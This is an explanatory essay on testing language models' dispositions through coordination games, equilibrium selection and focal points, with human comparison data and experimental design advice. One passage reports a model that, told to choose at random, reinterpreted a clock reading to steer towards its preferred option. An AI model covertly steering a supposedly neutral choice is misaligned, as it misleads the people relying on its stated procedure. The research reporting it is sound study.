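# Equilibrium selection and payoff ties as tests of language-model dispositions

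## What a choice among several equilibria can show about a language model

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry adds that the outcome may be one that no player intended. Economists have long used small games to find out what people want and what they expect of one another, and researchers now have language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. They usually want to learn a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies to choose one kind of outcome over another across games and wordings, such as favouring equal splits.

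A model's answers about its own dispositions are easier to collect than its choices, but they are a poor guide to how it behaves. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared what 25 models reported about their own values with the advice they gave in some 2,300 everyday dilemmas, and found that the reports predicted the advice badly. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive course. Choices are better evidence than self-descriptions, provided that a competent player could have chosen otherwise, and many games don't meet that condition.

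### Games, best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. A payoff table lists these payoffs. The table below uses the scores from a prompt that Affonso (2026) gave to 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Two players each pick J or F without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the model's score, and the second is its partner's.

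| | Partner picks J | Partner picks F |
|---|---|---|
| **Model picks J** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Model picks F** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is the prisoner's dilemma. J is the cooperative option and F the selfish one.

A best response is the option with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does. F is the model's best response whichever option the partner picks. If the partner picks J, the model gets 5 from F and 3 from J. If the partner picks F, the model gets 1 from F and 0 from J.

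A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, give the formal version. Write $s_i$ for player $i$'s choice, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The choices marked with a star form an equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

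$$s_i^* \in \arg\max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*).$$

The only equilibrium in the table is the cell where both players pick F, because either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. When both pick J, either could go from 3 to 5 by switching. When one picks J and the other F, the player who picked J could go from 0 to 1.

(For a language model these payoffs are just numbers in a prompt, and it never gets to spend them. Every test of this kind assumes that the model plays as though the points counted.)

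In this game, a player that counts only its own points picks F, while one that counts the two players' total picks J, because J raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner picks J, and from 2 to 5 if the partner picks F. The two aims therefore lead to different choices, but a player might also pick J because it failed to work out its best response. Affonso's results have the same ambiguity. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Affonso reads this as cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the known end of the game.

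Other games show nothing about a model's aims. If both the 5 and the 0 in the table are replaced with 2, J gives the model 3 points rather than 2 when the partner picks J, and 2 rather than 1 when the partner picks F. J also gives the partner more in both cases, so it raises the total. A model that pursues its own points, its partner's points or the sum will therefore pick J. Only a model that set out to hurt its partner would pick F.

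Probability theory puts the same thing more exactly. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is selfish or counts the total. After seeing it pick J, the tester should multiply the earlier odds between those two hypotheses by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{J} \mid \text{selfish})}{\Pr(\text{J} \mid \text{counts the total})}.$$

In the altered game, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the odds would barely change even after a thousand repetitions. Such a game is still useful for checking that the model can read the table and treats points as worth having.

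### Where payoffs leave the choice open

Go back to the original table and replace only the 5 with a 2.

| | Partner picks J | Partner picks F |
|---|---|---|
| **Model picks J** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Model picks F** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

J is now the best response to J, since 3 is more than 2, and F is still the best response to F. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which both players pick J and another in which both pick F. In a third, both players choose by tossing a fair coin. The better option for a selfish player depends on the probability $q$ that the partner picks J. On average, J yields $3q$ and F yields $2q + (1 - q)$, which is $1 + q$, so J is better when $q$ is above one half.

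So a competent, selfish player could pick either option, and picking F does not indicate confusion. Aharon and colleagues say that when a game has several Nash equilibria, the theory alone does not predict which will occur. Something other than the payoffs must tip the model towards one of them, which is why such games are attractive as tests. The 25 models in Affonso's trials scored similarly on coordination, so a tester needs to record which equilibrium a model heads for as well as whether it coordinates.

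Sometimes payoffs give players no reason to prefer one equilibrium over another. Aharon and colleagues describe two agents who must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, the 100 matching pairs are equilibria, and they all pay the same. Two players who chose at random would match one time in a hundred, but people do far better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

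In a classic demonstration from *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. Neither person had been told where to go, and they had no prior understanding and no way to communicate. He also asked them to name the exact minute of the meeting. Any place and any minute would have worked if both people named them. More than half named the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone named noon.

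Schelling called answers like these focal points, meaning options that players expect each other to choose because they stand out. What stands out depends on who the players are. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview, Steelman recorded an explanation for the choice of the station. Many of the original respondents were students in New England, where most colleges took only men or only women. Couples met in New York, where all the trains ran to Grand Central and the information desk was the usual meeting place. Schelling reported that later students almost never gave that answer. The original respondents' choice was evidence of a shared habit and of each person's confidence that the other shared it, not of fondness for the station.

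The other kind of open choice is a payoff tie, in which two or more options give the chooser exactly the same payoff. It doesn't require a second player, but it can include one. Suppose a model gets 3 points whatever it does, while its partner gets 3 if the model picks J and nothing if it picks F. A model that maximises its own score has no reason to prefer either option. If the model picks J nearly every time, concern for the partner is a natural explanation, though there are others.

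Philosophers describe this difficulty by distinguishing picking from choosing. In *Picking and Choosing*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use "choosing" only for cases where a person's preference for one option determines what they take. Sunstein writes in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives and decide without a reason for one over the other. The traditional examples are a hungry man before two identical dates and a donkey between two equal piles of hay. According to Stone's *The Concept of Picking* (2011), when reasons run out, the agent falls back on some causal process that has nothing to do with reasons.

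That process can be perfectly regular, which makes it hard to infer preferences from behaviour. Pettigrew's *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, discusses the example of a shopper who faces rows of near-identical soup cans and adopts a policy of always taking the left-hand one. An observer might infer that the shopper prefers left-hand cans, but the shopper adopted the policy because they were indifferent between the cans.

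### Four causes of an open choice

When payoffs do not settle a model's choice, at least four things can:

- a preference over outcomes, so that the model picks an option for the result it leads to;
- a belief about what the other player will do;
- a learned convention, which is a way of coordinating that players follow because they expect others to, although another would have served as well;
- a response to position or wording, such as a habit of taking the first option in the list.

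Suppose a model picks J in 80 of 100 runs of the two-equilibrium game above. It may prefer the outcome that gives both players 3. It may judge its partner more likely than not to pick J. Its training text may have included many discussions of similar games in which the players cooperate. Or J may have come first in the prompt. Only the first of these explanations is a preference, and the count of 80 fits all four about equally well, so it does little to separate them.

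A language model's preferences can affect its open choices. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In fresh conversations, the models then had to pick one of two activities for a group of friends, completely at random and without regard to any preference. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. When the model could consult a clock as a source of randomness, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the clock reading meant after seeing it and could still steer towards its preferred activity. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Because the models scored the activities separately, a correlation between scores and picks is much better evidence of a preference than a lopsided count of picks would be. However, Betley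 and colleagues could not fully rule out that the scores reflected what the model thought was good for the friends.

A player's beliefs about what the other player will do can lead them to choose an equilibrium they like less. Schelling offered two players, A and B, a prize for matching on heads or tails. Matching on heads paid A $3 and B $2, matching on tails paid A $2 and B $3, and a mismatch paid nothing. Of the 22 people in the role of B, 15 chose heads, the equilibrium that paid them less. They probably did so because people usually say heads first in "heads or tails", and each player expected the other to be guided by that. An observer who treated each choice as a preference would instead conclude that most B players wanted A to come out ahead.

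Conventions are harder to separate from beliefs, because a convention normally works through beliefs. The modern account goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in *Convention* (1969) treated conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems in a group. In Britain, for example, each driver keeps left because the others do, and the right would have served just as well. As a working distinction, a belief about a particular partner should change when the model learns something new about that partner, whereas a learned pattern may continue regardless, even with no partner at all. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that individuals also develop conventions, which coordinate their past and future selves. The shopper's rule about soup cans looks like one of these.

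Players can also use an option's position to coordinate. In another of Schelling's problems, people won a reward for voting with the majority, and two candidates, Jones and Robinson, were tied after the first ballot. Of 18 respondents, 16 voted for Jones, apparently because Jones was listed earlier, although Schelling had expected the tie to make agreement difficult. This was good play for people trying to match, but a model with a mere position bias (a tendency to choose an option because of where it stands) would vote the same way. Aharon and colleagues found something close to such a bias when they shuffled the order of the answers between runs. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then fell back on a rule such as taking whatever came first.

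### What the word "disposition" claims

We can do all this without taking a view on whether language models have experiences. To say that something has a disposition is to say what it would do under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the example of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck, and this doesn't imply that the glass feels anything. "Preference" can be used in the same limited sense, so that a model prefers an outcome if it reliably picks whichever option leads to it.

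Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, study belief by asking whether one number, inferred from a model's answers to some prompts, predicts its answers to others. They set aside the question of what belief fundamentally is. They tried 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three domains, including the hidden-role game Werewolf. The predictions did well for the most capable models, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index of how often they rank responses in the right order. Weaker models were much less predictable. A tester can check a supposed disposition in the same way, by inferring it from some of a model's answers and seeing whether it predicts the others.

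Philosophers also describe two ways behaviour can mislead us about a disposition. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would mimic fragility if someone who hated the sound it made when struck tore it apart on hearing it. In games, an instruction to maximise points could similarly mask a model's tendency to share, and a model that always takes the first option will mimic a cooperative one whenever the cooperative option comes first.

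The obvious remedy is to repeat the test in different settings. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) holds that a measured disposition describes a model only to the extent that it recurs across items, framings and tasks. Some models may have no stable disposition. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can reason well and still make circular choices, taking one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

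Even consistent behaviour leaves some doubt about a model's dispositions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them, so two systems may behave identically throughout an evaluation and differ outside it. Running more games of the same design would do little to resolve this doubt, and games in which the rival dispositions would lead to different choices would help more.

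## Designing a game in which rival dispositions pick different equilibria

A tester can build a game that separates rival dispositions in four steps:

1. Name the dispositions that might explain the model's behaviour.
2. Write each one as a rule that takes a payoff table and returns an option.
3. Work out which equilibrium each rule picks in a candidate game.
4. Change the payoffs until the picks differ.

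In *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss tested whether people coordinate on equal payoffs, using 126 students in Madrid. They compared the rule of choosing the equilibrium with the smallest gap between the players' payoffs with six rival rules. The rivals included choosing the largest total payoff, choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium (roughly, the safer one when the other player's choice is uncertain) and going for the highest payoff in the table. They then listed what each of the two players should choose under each rule in six games, which makes 12 choices per rule. On average, two rules differ on about six of the 12 choices, and the equality rule differs from every rival on at least four.

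To write the rule down, the tester has to decide what a word like "fair" means. López-Pérez and colleagues judge fairness by the payoffs in one equilibrium. *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025) uses eight games designed so that stability, efficiency and fairness vary independently. It counts a game as fair if the two players' payoffs, summed over all outcomes, are equal. These definitions can conflict. In the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game, two players want to match but disagree about which match is better. Suppose one match gives payoffs of (10, 7), the other gives (7, 10), and a mismatch gives both players nothing. Each player's payoffs sum to 17, so the game is fair by the summed definition, but the players get unequal payoffs in either match.

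It's also a poor test of most dispositions. Both matches have the same total and gap, so a rule based on totals or gaps doesn't distinguish them. López-Pérez and colleagues left the game out because it does not easily separate their rules.

### A game with three equilibria

Suppose two players must each name K, M or T without communicating, and get nothing unless they name the same one. Game theorists call the players the row player and the column player, because one's options label the rows of the payoff table and the other's label the columns.

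| Both name | Row player gets | Column player gets | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| **M** | 4 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| **T** | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Each match is an equilibrium. If both name K, a player who switches alone drops from 5 to 0. If both name M, the row player would lose 4 by switching and the column player 9, and if both name T they would lose 7 and 3. A mismatch is never an equilibrium, because either player could go from 0 to a positive payoff by switching to the other's option. (There are four more equilibria in which the players randomise, but they don't matter here.)

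The next table shows which match each disposition favours in each role. It includes generosity, which means wanting the partner to get as much as possible.

| Disposition | As row player | As column player |
|---|---|---|
| Equality (smallest gap) | K | K |
| Largest total | M | M |
| Self-interest (highest own payoff) | T | M |
| Generosity (highest payoff for the partner) | M | T |

For the row player, equality, self-interest and the largest total each lead to a different option, but generosity leads to the same option as the largest total. For the column player, self-interest and the largest total both lead to M, so a tester who used only that role and always saw M could not tell whether the model was selfish or maximizing the total. No two of the four dispositions give the same pair of answers across the two roles, so a tester who runs both can separate them all. This means running the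 prompt again with the two players' payoffs exchanged. Affonso included a standard and a transposed version of the Battle of the Sexes.

These rules describe which match a player prefers. The player may still settle for a different match because of what it believes about its partner, as in Schelling's heads-or-tails game. A later section covers this problem.

A model that consistently chooses K in both roles could favor equal payoffs, or it could favor the highest payoff for the worse-off player, who gets 5 under K, 4 under M and 3 under T. Replacing (5, 5) with (3, 3) separates these explanations, because K would still be the only match with equal payoffs, but M would give the worse-off player more.

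K is also the middle option for both players. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, found that pairs of people were more likely to agree on an equal contract when it was a compromise between two unequal ones than when there was only one unequal contract. Their pairs could chat and make binding agreements (as the 2018 published version explains), so the effect may not carry over to a game without communication. Changing the payoffs of the three matches to (5, 5), (7, 2) and (10, 1) would guard against it anyway, because the equal match would no longer be in the middle and a model that favors compromises should move to (7, 2).

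The tester should also vary how much payoff the players give up for equality. When López-Pérez and colleagues offered an equal equilibrium of (120, 120) against one of (90, 160), 83 per cent of choices fitted the equal one, although it had the slightly smaller total. Risk dominance also favours the equal equilibrium in that game, so the result can't be attributed to equality alone. When the equal equilibrium paid (40, 40) and the other paid (90, 100), only 37 per cent of choices fitted the equal one. A language model may likewise prefer equality only while the sacrifice is small enough. Raising the payoffs for M in steps would show at what point the model stops choosing K.

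A computer can do some of this searching. Yang, Leqi and colleagues (2019), in *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior*, treat the design of a game as a problem of maximising mutual information, which is the amount that a choice is expected to reveal about the player. Write $D$ for the disposition, $X$ for the choice and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Then

$$I(D;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid D).$$

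Suppose equality, the largest total and self-interest are equally likely, and the model never departs from its rule. Its choice in the row role then yields $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify the disposition, while its choice in the column role yields only 0.92 bits. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2020), in *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types*, tested optimised design on people and found that the resulting game needed significantly less data to tell behavioural models apart than the one experts suggested. However, such a search can only distinguish between the rules included in it.

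### Which option, as well as whether the players matched

How often the players match is a poor measure of their dispositions in a coordination game. Suppose copies of one model played the game above against each other. Two copies that favour equality would always match on K, and two that favour the largest total would always match on M, so both pairs would score 100 per cent. Two selfish copies would name T and M and score zero, as would two generous ones. The score therefore doesn't distinguish equality from the largest total, or selfishness from generosity, and it makes selfish and generous models look incompetent even though every copy followed its rule perfectly.

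Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, ran into this problem when they had four open-weight models play a catalogue of 144 two-player games. Eighteen of the games have two equilibria, and in half of those each equilibrium favours a different player. The researchers treat match rates in that half as only descriptive, because they reflect both skill at coordinating and a view about who should get more. Affonso extracted two measures from coordination games, a coordination rate and a preferred-option rate. A tester should at least log the role, the payoffs, the exact prompt and both players' choices for every run, since a match rate is easy to compute from these details later but doesn't preserve them.

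Payoffs are also a poor substitute for choices. Aharon and colleagues used a bargaining game in which two players assign disks on a board to themselves or each other, and lose points on any disk they disagree about. They compared GPT-oss-120B with simple programs, including a cooperative one that gives each disk to the nearest player and a greedy one that claims every disk. The model performed much like the cooperative program on missed equilibria and lost points. This suggests the model may follow a similar rule, but players can lose similar amounts while disagreeing about different disks, so a disk-by-disk comparison would reveal more about the model's rule.

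### How much a result proves

Models don't follow a rule every time. Suppose a model that favours equality names K in 80 per cent of runs and a selfish one names it in 30 per cent. Every K then multiplies the odds in favour of equality by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Every other answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If the model names K in seven runs out of ten, the combined factor is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{3} \approx 22.$$

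So the result favours equality by about 22 to 1. A tester who initially thought selfishness ten times more likely than equality would now favour equality by only about 2 to 1. The ratio also changes considerably with the number of K picks. Eight would raise it to 209 to 1, six would lower it to 2.4 to 1, and five would favour selfishness by about 4 to 1.

This calculation compares only the two hypotheses that go into it. A habit of picking K 70 per cent of the time for some unrelated reason would fit seven K picks in ten slightly better than the equality hypothesis does.

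The 80 and the 30 also need some justification. Human players' choices provide a rough guide. When López-Pérez and colleagues allowed for five kinds of player, about 19 per cent of choices departed from the rule that fitted the player best. A tester can instead instruct a language model to be selfish or to avoid inequality and count how often it picks each option. Ferraz and colleagues gave their models fixed instructions of this kind, but these changed only some choices, so the tester would have to check that the model followed them.

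### Many wordings and many payoffs

The factor of 22 holds only if the ten runs are independent evidence about the model, but ten runs of one prompt are evidence only about that prompt.

In Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models played a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster wrote each decision in 12 versions that differed only in the letters and order of the options. In one part of the experiment, when Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, could reason first, it gave the same answer in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 prompts, so the last 39 replies to each of those prompts added almost no information. When the three open-weight models had to answer immediately, the choice rate differed detectably between the 12 versions in 35 of 36 comparisons.

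If a prompt always produces the same answer, ten picks of K provide only as much evidence as one, a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1. Treating the picks as independent and multiplying their ratios would wrongly give about 18,000 to 1.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the relevant formula for a single prompt. For an average over $n$ independently chosen wordings, with $m$ runs of each, it becomes

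$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of K under a given wording. More runs per wording shrink only the second term. Say half of all wordings lead the model to K 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. With 12 wordings and 10 runs of each, the standard error of the average is 6.9 percentage points. Going to 1,000 runs of each wording only brings it down to 5.8, whereas using 48 wordings with 10 runs of each brings it down to 3.4.

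One run per wording is fine for estimating the average, but a tester who also wants to know how much the wording matters needs several runs of each. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single output per prompt confuses chance variation with the effect of the prompt, which can make wording look more important than it is. The tester should also swap options between positions and labels from the start, to avoid mistaking position bias for a preference for equality. A later section covers this technique, called mirrored presentation.

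Payoffs also need to vary, because a rule can fit one game perfectly and make no sense in the next. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), which builds AI agents to predict human play, gives the example of an agent told to offer between $6 and $9 at random. This rule might reproduce people's offers when they have $20 to share, but it would be nonsense with $5. Similarly, "favours equality" and "likes the number 5" predict the same choices in the game above unless the payoffs change.

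Manning and Horton dealt with this by defining a family of games. They listed several features, such as the range of possible choices and the size of the bonus, and combined their settings in every possible way, which produced 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 of these at random for people to play, so that their estimates apply to the whole family. The same approach would work for the three-option game. A researcher could generate payoffs at random, keep the games in which the rival rules lead to different matches, and sample from those. The results would then apply only to games that pass this filter, not to games in general.

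Whether the rules pick different equilibria depends on how the payoffs relate to one another, so multiplying every payoff by the same number is a weaker form of variation. It leaves the equilibria and every rule's pick unchanged. In Foster's experiment, making the base prize ten times larger changed no model's average choice rate by more than 4.4 points.

### Choices about the set-up

Repeating a game can change which choices a disposition favours. If the players of the three-option game alternate between M and T, the row player averages 5.5 points and the column player 6. Both do better than they would by always naming K, and the gap between them is small. A pair that cares about equality might well take turns, and a tester would never see them choose K. Behaviour also shifts as the players react to each other. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025)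 reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, moved from almost complete misalignment to moderate alignment over repeated rounds of the Battle of the Sexes without communication. One-shot play is therefore the cleaner measure of which equilibrium a model favours, but repeated play is better for testing whether its cooperation depends on there being future rounds. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and then never in the last round, which a one-shot game could not have shown.

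**Familiar or newly made games.** Models have read about the famous games and may reproduce the published results without reasoning about the game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this by changing the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour was no longer rewarded. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally gives both players nothing, but here it gave the responder 40 points, so a responder who wanted points should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models had the right threshold. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the threshold usually reported for people. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so frontier models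 may do much better. Researchers need to change the payoffs rather than just ask a model whether it recognises the game, because recognition did not predict how the models behaved.

**The stated opponent.** Foster's prompt mentions only "another participant". *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) varied only the description of the opponents in its prompts for a number-guessing game, calling them humans in one and other AI models in another. Either approach is defensible, but the tester should not change the opponent and the payoffs at the same time, because a change in the model's choice could then come from a change in its beliefs about the opponent. Foster's prompt also doesn't tell the model to earn as much as possible, an instruction that can mask other aims.

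Whether a model reasons freely or gives a one-word answer can matter as much as the payoffs. Bin Tareaf found that asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Reasoning may reduce superficial influences. When the models Foster tested reasoned, the order of the options mattered mainly where the payoffs left them indifferent. But reasoning doesn't reliably help models coordinate. Aharon and colleagues found no clear improvement when they raised the reasoning level of OpenAI's GPT-oss models, and sometimes coordination got worse. A tester should treat the two formats as separate conditions and give more weight to the one the model will use in practice.

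## Testing focal points in games where only matching matters

In the three-option game with K, M and T, matches had different payoffs, so a player's disposition could guide its choice. In a pure coordination game, players score only if they choose the same option, and every match has the same payoffs. A player that cares about equality, its own score or the total therefore has no reason to prefer one match to another. It has to choose by the labels, based on which word, year or place stands out to it and which one it expects to stand out to its partner.

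The payoffs need to be exactly equal. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that salient labels often help people coordinate when payoffs are equal, but lose much of their effect when payoffs differ even slightly.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

A model told to match a partner's colour may name red because it inferred that its partner would expect red, or because it names red whenever someone asks it for a colour. The answer alone fits both explanations, so experimenters ask separate groups the same question under different instructions.

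Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, used two groups. One group of 88 people simply picked an answer, and another group of 90 tried to give the same answer as a partner. Wang (2024), in *Coordination*, a set of lecture slides, lists the most common answer in each group:

| Question | Most common pick | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) |
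| Year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) |
| Colour | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) |
| Gender | Him (53.4%) | Him (84.4%) |
| Date | 25 December (5.7%) | 25 December (44.4%) |
| Boy's name | John (9.1%) | John (50.0%) |
| Flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) |

For the flower, the date, the name and the gender, both groups had the same leading answer, but the coordinators, who were trying to match, agreed on it far more. For the year, the number and the colour, the two groups had different leading answers. Most of the coordinators were not naming their favourites. For instance, 40 per cent of them chose the number 1, but no more than 11.4 per cent of the pickers can have done so. An observer who saw only the coordinators' answers would have thought that red was more popular than blue.

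Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used a third instruction in *Explaining Focal Points*, asking players to guess what a partner would choose. Aharon and colleagues adapted all three instructions for language models. In their "pick" prompt, the model earns the points shown on the option it chooses, and the payoffs are tied because every option shows the same number. In "guess", the model earns the points only if it names its partner's choice. In "coordinate", both players earn the points only if they name the same option.

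Here is how a tester might read some possible answers to a question about colours:

| Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Red | Red | The model expects its partner's inclination to differ from its own |
| Blue | Blue | Purple | The model looks for an answer that would suit two players who are both trying to match |
| Blue | Blue | Blue | The model has a habit of saying blue, or expects its partner to be inclined towards blue as well |

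The last row is a particular problem with language models because testers often use self-play, in which copies of one model play each other. A model that always says "blue" will match its copies every time, as would a one-line program that prints "blue", and neither needs to reason about a partner. A high match rate under "coordinate" is therefore evidence of coordination only to the extent that it exceeds the match rate under "pick". If the "pick" answers already agree perfectly, the match rate can't rise, so the tester needs a question with more varied picks, or cross-play, in which different models play each other.

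### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. If $n$ players choose among $m$ options, and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$, then

$$\mathrm{CI} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs of players. Both players chose the first option in $6 \times 5 = 30$ of these pairs and the second in $3 \times 2 = 6$. The player who chose the third option matches nobody, so the index is 36/90, or 0.4.

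That number is hard to interpret without knowing the number of options, $m$, because 0.4 is low with two options and high with twenty. Multiplying it by $m$ gives the normalised index, which is 1.2 here. Two players who choose uniformly at random match with probability $1/m$, so random play gives an index of about 1 for any $m$. The maximum is $m$, which players reach when they all choose the same option.

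Mehta and colleagues' open questions have no fixed number of options, but the plain index can still be calculated. Of the 90 coordinators, 55 named 1990, so at least 37 per cent of pairs matched on the year. Among the pickers, no year got more than seven votes, so fewer than 7 per cent of pairs matched.

Like a match rate, the index doesn't show which answer the players agreed on. If one group always says Florida and another always says Ontario, both get the maximum score, even though a player from one group would never match a player from the other. This matters when comparing models with people.

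### Two explanations of how people do it

Bardsley and colleagues set out to test two theories of how people find focal points.

In cognitive hierarchy theory, players reason about their partners in steps. A player at the lowest step picks whatever comes to mind. A player one step up expects such a partner and names the option that partner is most likely to pick. Players at each later step expect partners from the lower steps and reply to them. In a matching game, the best reply to an expected answer is to repeat it, so these players name the same option too. If the theory is right, coordinators should mostly give the same answers as guessers, because both are predicting what people are inclined to pick.

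In team reasoning, a player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what will my partner do?", and then follows the rule that would work best if both players followed it. One of Bardsley and colleagues' questions offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Two players who knew only that the first four are American states and that Ontario is a Canadian province would match one time in four if both followed the rule "name a state", but every time if both followed the rule "name the province". A team reasoner would choose Ontario even if nobody were naturally inclined to pick it, whereas a step-by-step reasoner would then have no reason to.

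Aharon and colleagues generalize this idea. They sort the equilibria into sets whose members are equally salient to each player. If exactly one set has a single member, the players can coordinate on that equilibrium, even if they disagree about how salient the others are. If several sets have a single member, the players also need to agree on which of those equilibria stands out most.

Some human choices do look like team reasoning. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, mention experiments in which people chose Mannheim over Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, and glass over diamond, emerald and sapphire. Few people would probably choose glass if they weren't trying to match someone else's choice.

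Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, each with around 50 participants and 14 multiple-choice questions. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The average normalised indices suggest that the Amsterdam experiment was the one that supported team reasoning. The Amsterdam averages were 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. The guesses were barely more concentrated than random choices, so the coordinators must have been doing something other than predicting picks. In Nottingham the averages were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. Most of the increase there had already appeared among the guessers, as we would expect if coordinators mainly predict one another's inclinations.

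Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, later tested team reasoning against a simpler account, in which players give the best response to a partner who chooses uniformly at random. They designed new games in which the two accounts predict different choices, and the results were inconsistent with the random-partner account. Even so, the Nottingham results make it unlikely that people always use team reasoning.

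The form of the question may affect which method people use. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had 100 students play matching games in 16 categories, such as fruits and car makers. Each student got half of the categories as open questions and half as lists of five options. Open questions produced significantly more coordination in six categories and lists in only one, at a fairly lenient 10 per cent threshold, even though lists offer fewer ways to miss. Two randomly drawn students matched on a sport 85 per cent of the time with the open question and 65 per cent with the list. Metals were the exception, at 24 per cent with the open question and 57 per cent with the list.

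A second experiment traced this to the rules people use. The researchers asked people to apply seven rules, such as naming their favourite, the best-known option or the odd one out. Each rule, if everybody used it, would have produced more matches with lists than with open questions. But people used the rules at different rates in the two formats. For example, an American who sees Ford listed with Ferrari, Mercedes, BMW and Honda can easily pick it as the odd one out, but Ford is not an obvious odd one out when they can name any car maker.

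When a language model chooses from a list, its answers show what stands out in that list. Comparing a model's open answers with people's choices from five options is therefore risky.

### Language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues asked more than 20 models all 28 of the human questions. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models that expose their full reasoning: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's two GPT-oss models. These models are not recent, and frontier models may behave differently.

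The headline result is that the models beat people under "pick", and that their advantage shrinks under "guess" and "coordinate". With all seven models pooled, they remain competitive on the Amsterdam questions but clearly trail people on the Nottingham ones. The picture is kinder to the models when the researchers pool only models from one family. These are the average normalised indices:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
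|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam: people** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Amsterdam: Llama** | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| **Amsterdam: Qwen** | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham: people** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| **Nottingham: Llama** | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| **Nottingham: Qwen** | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

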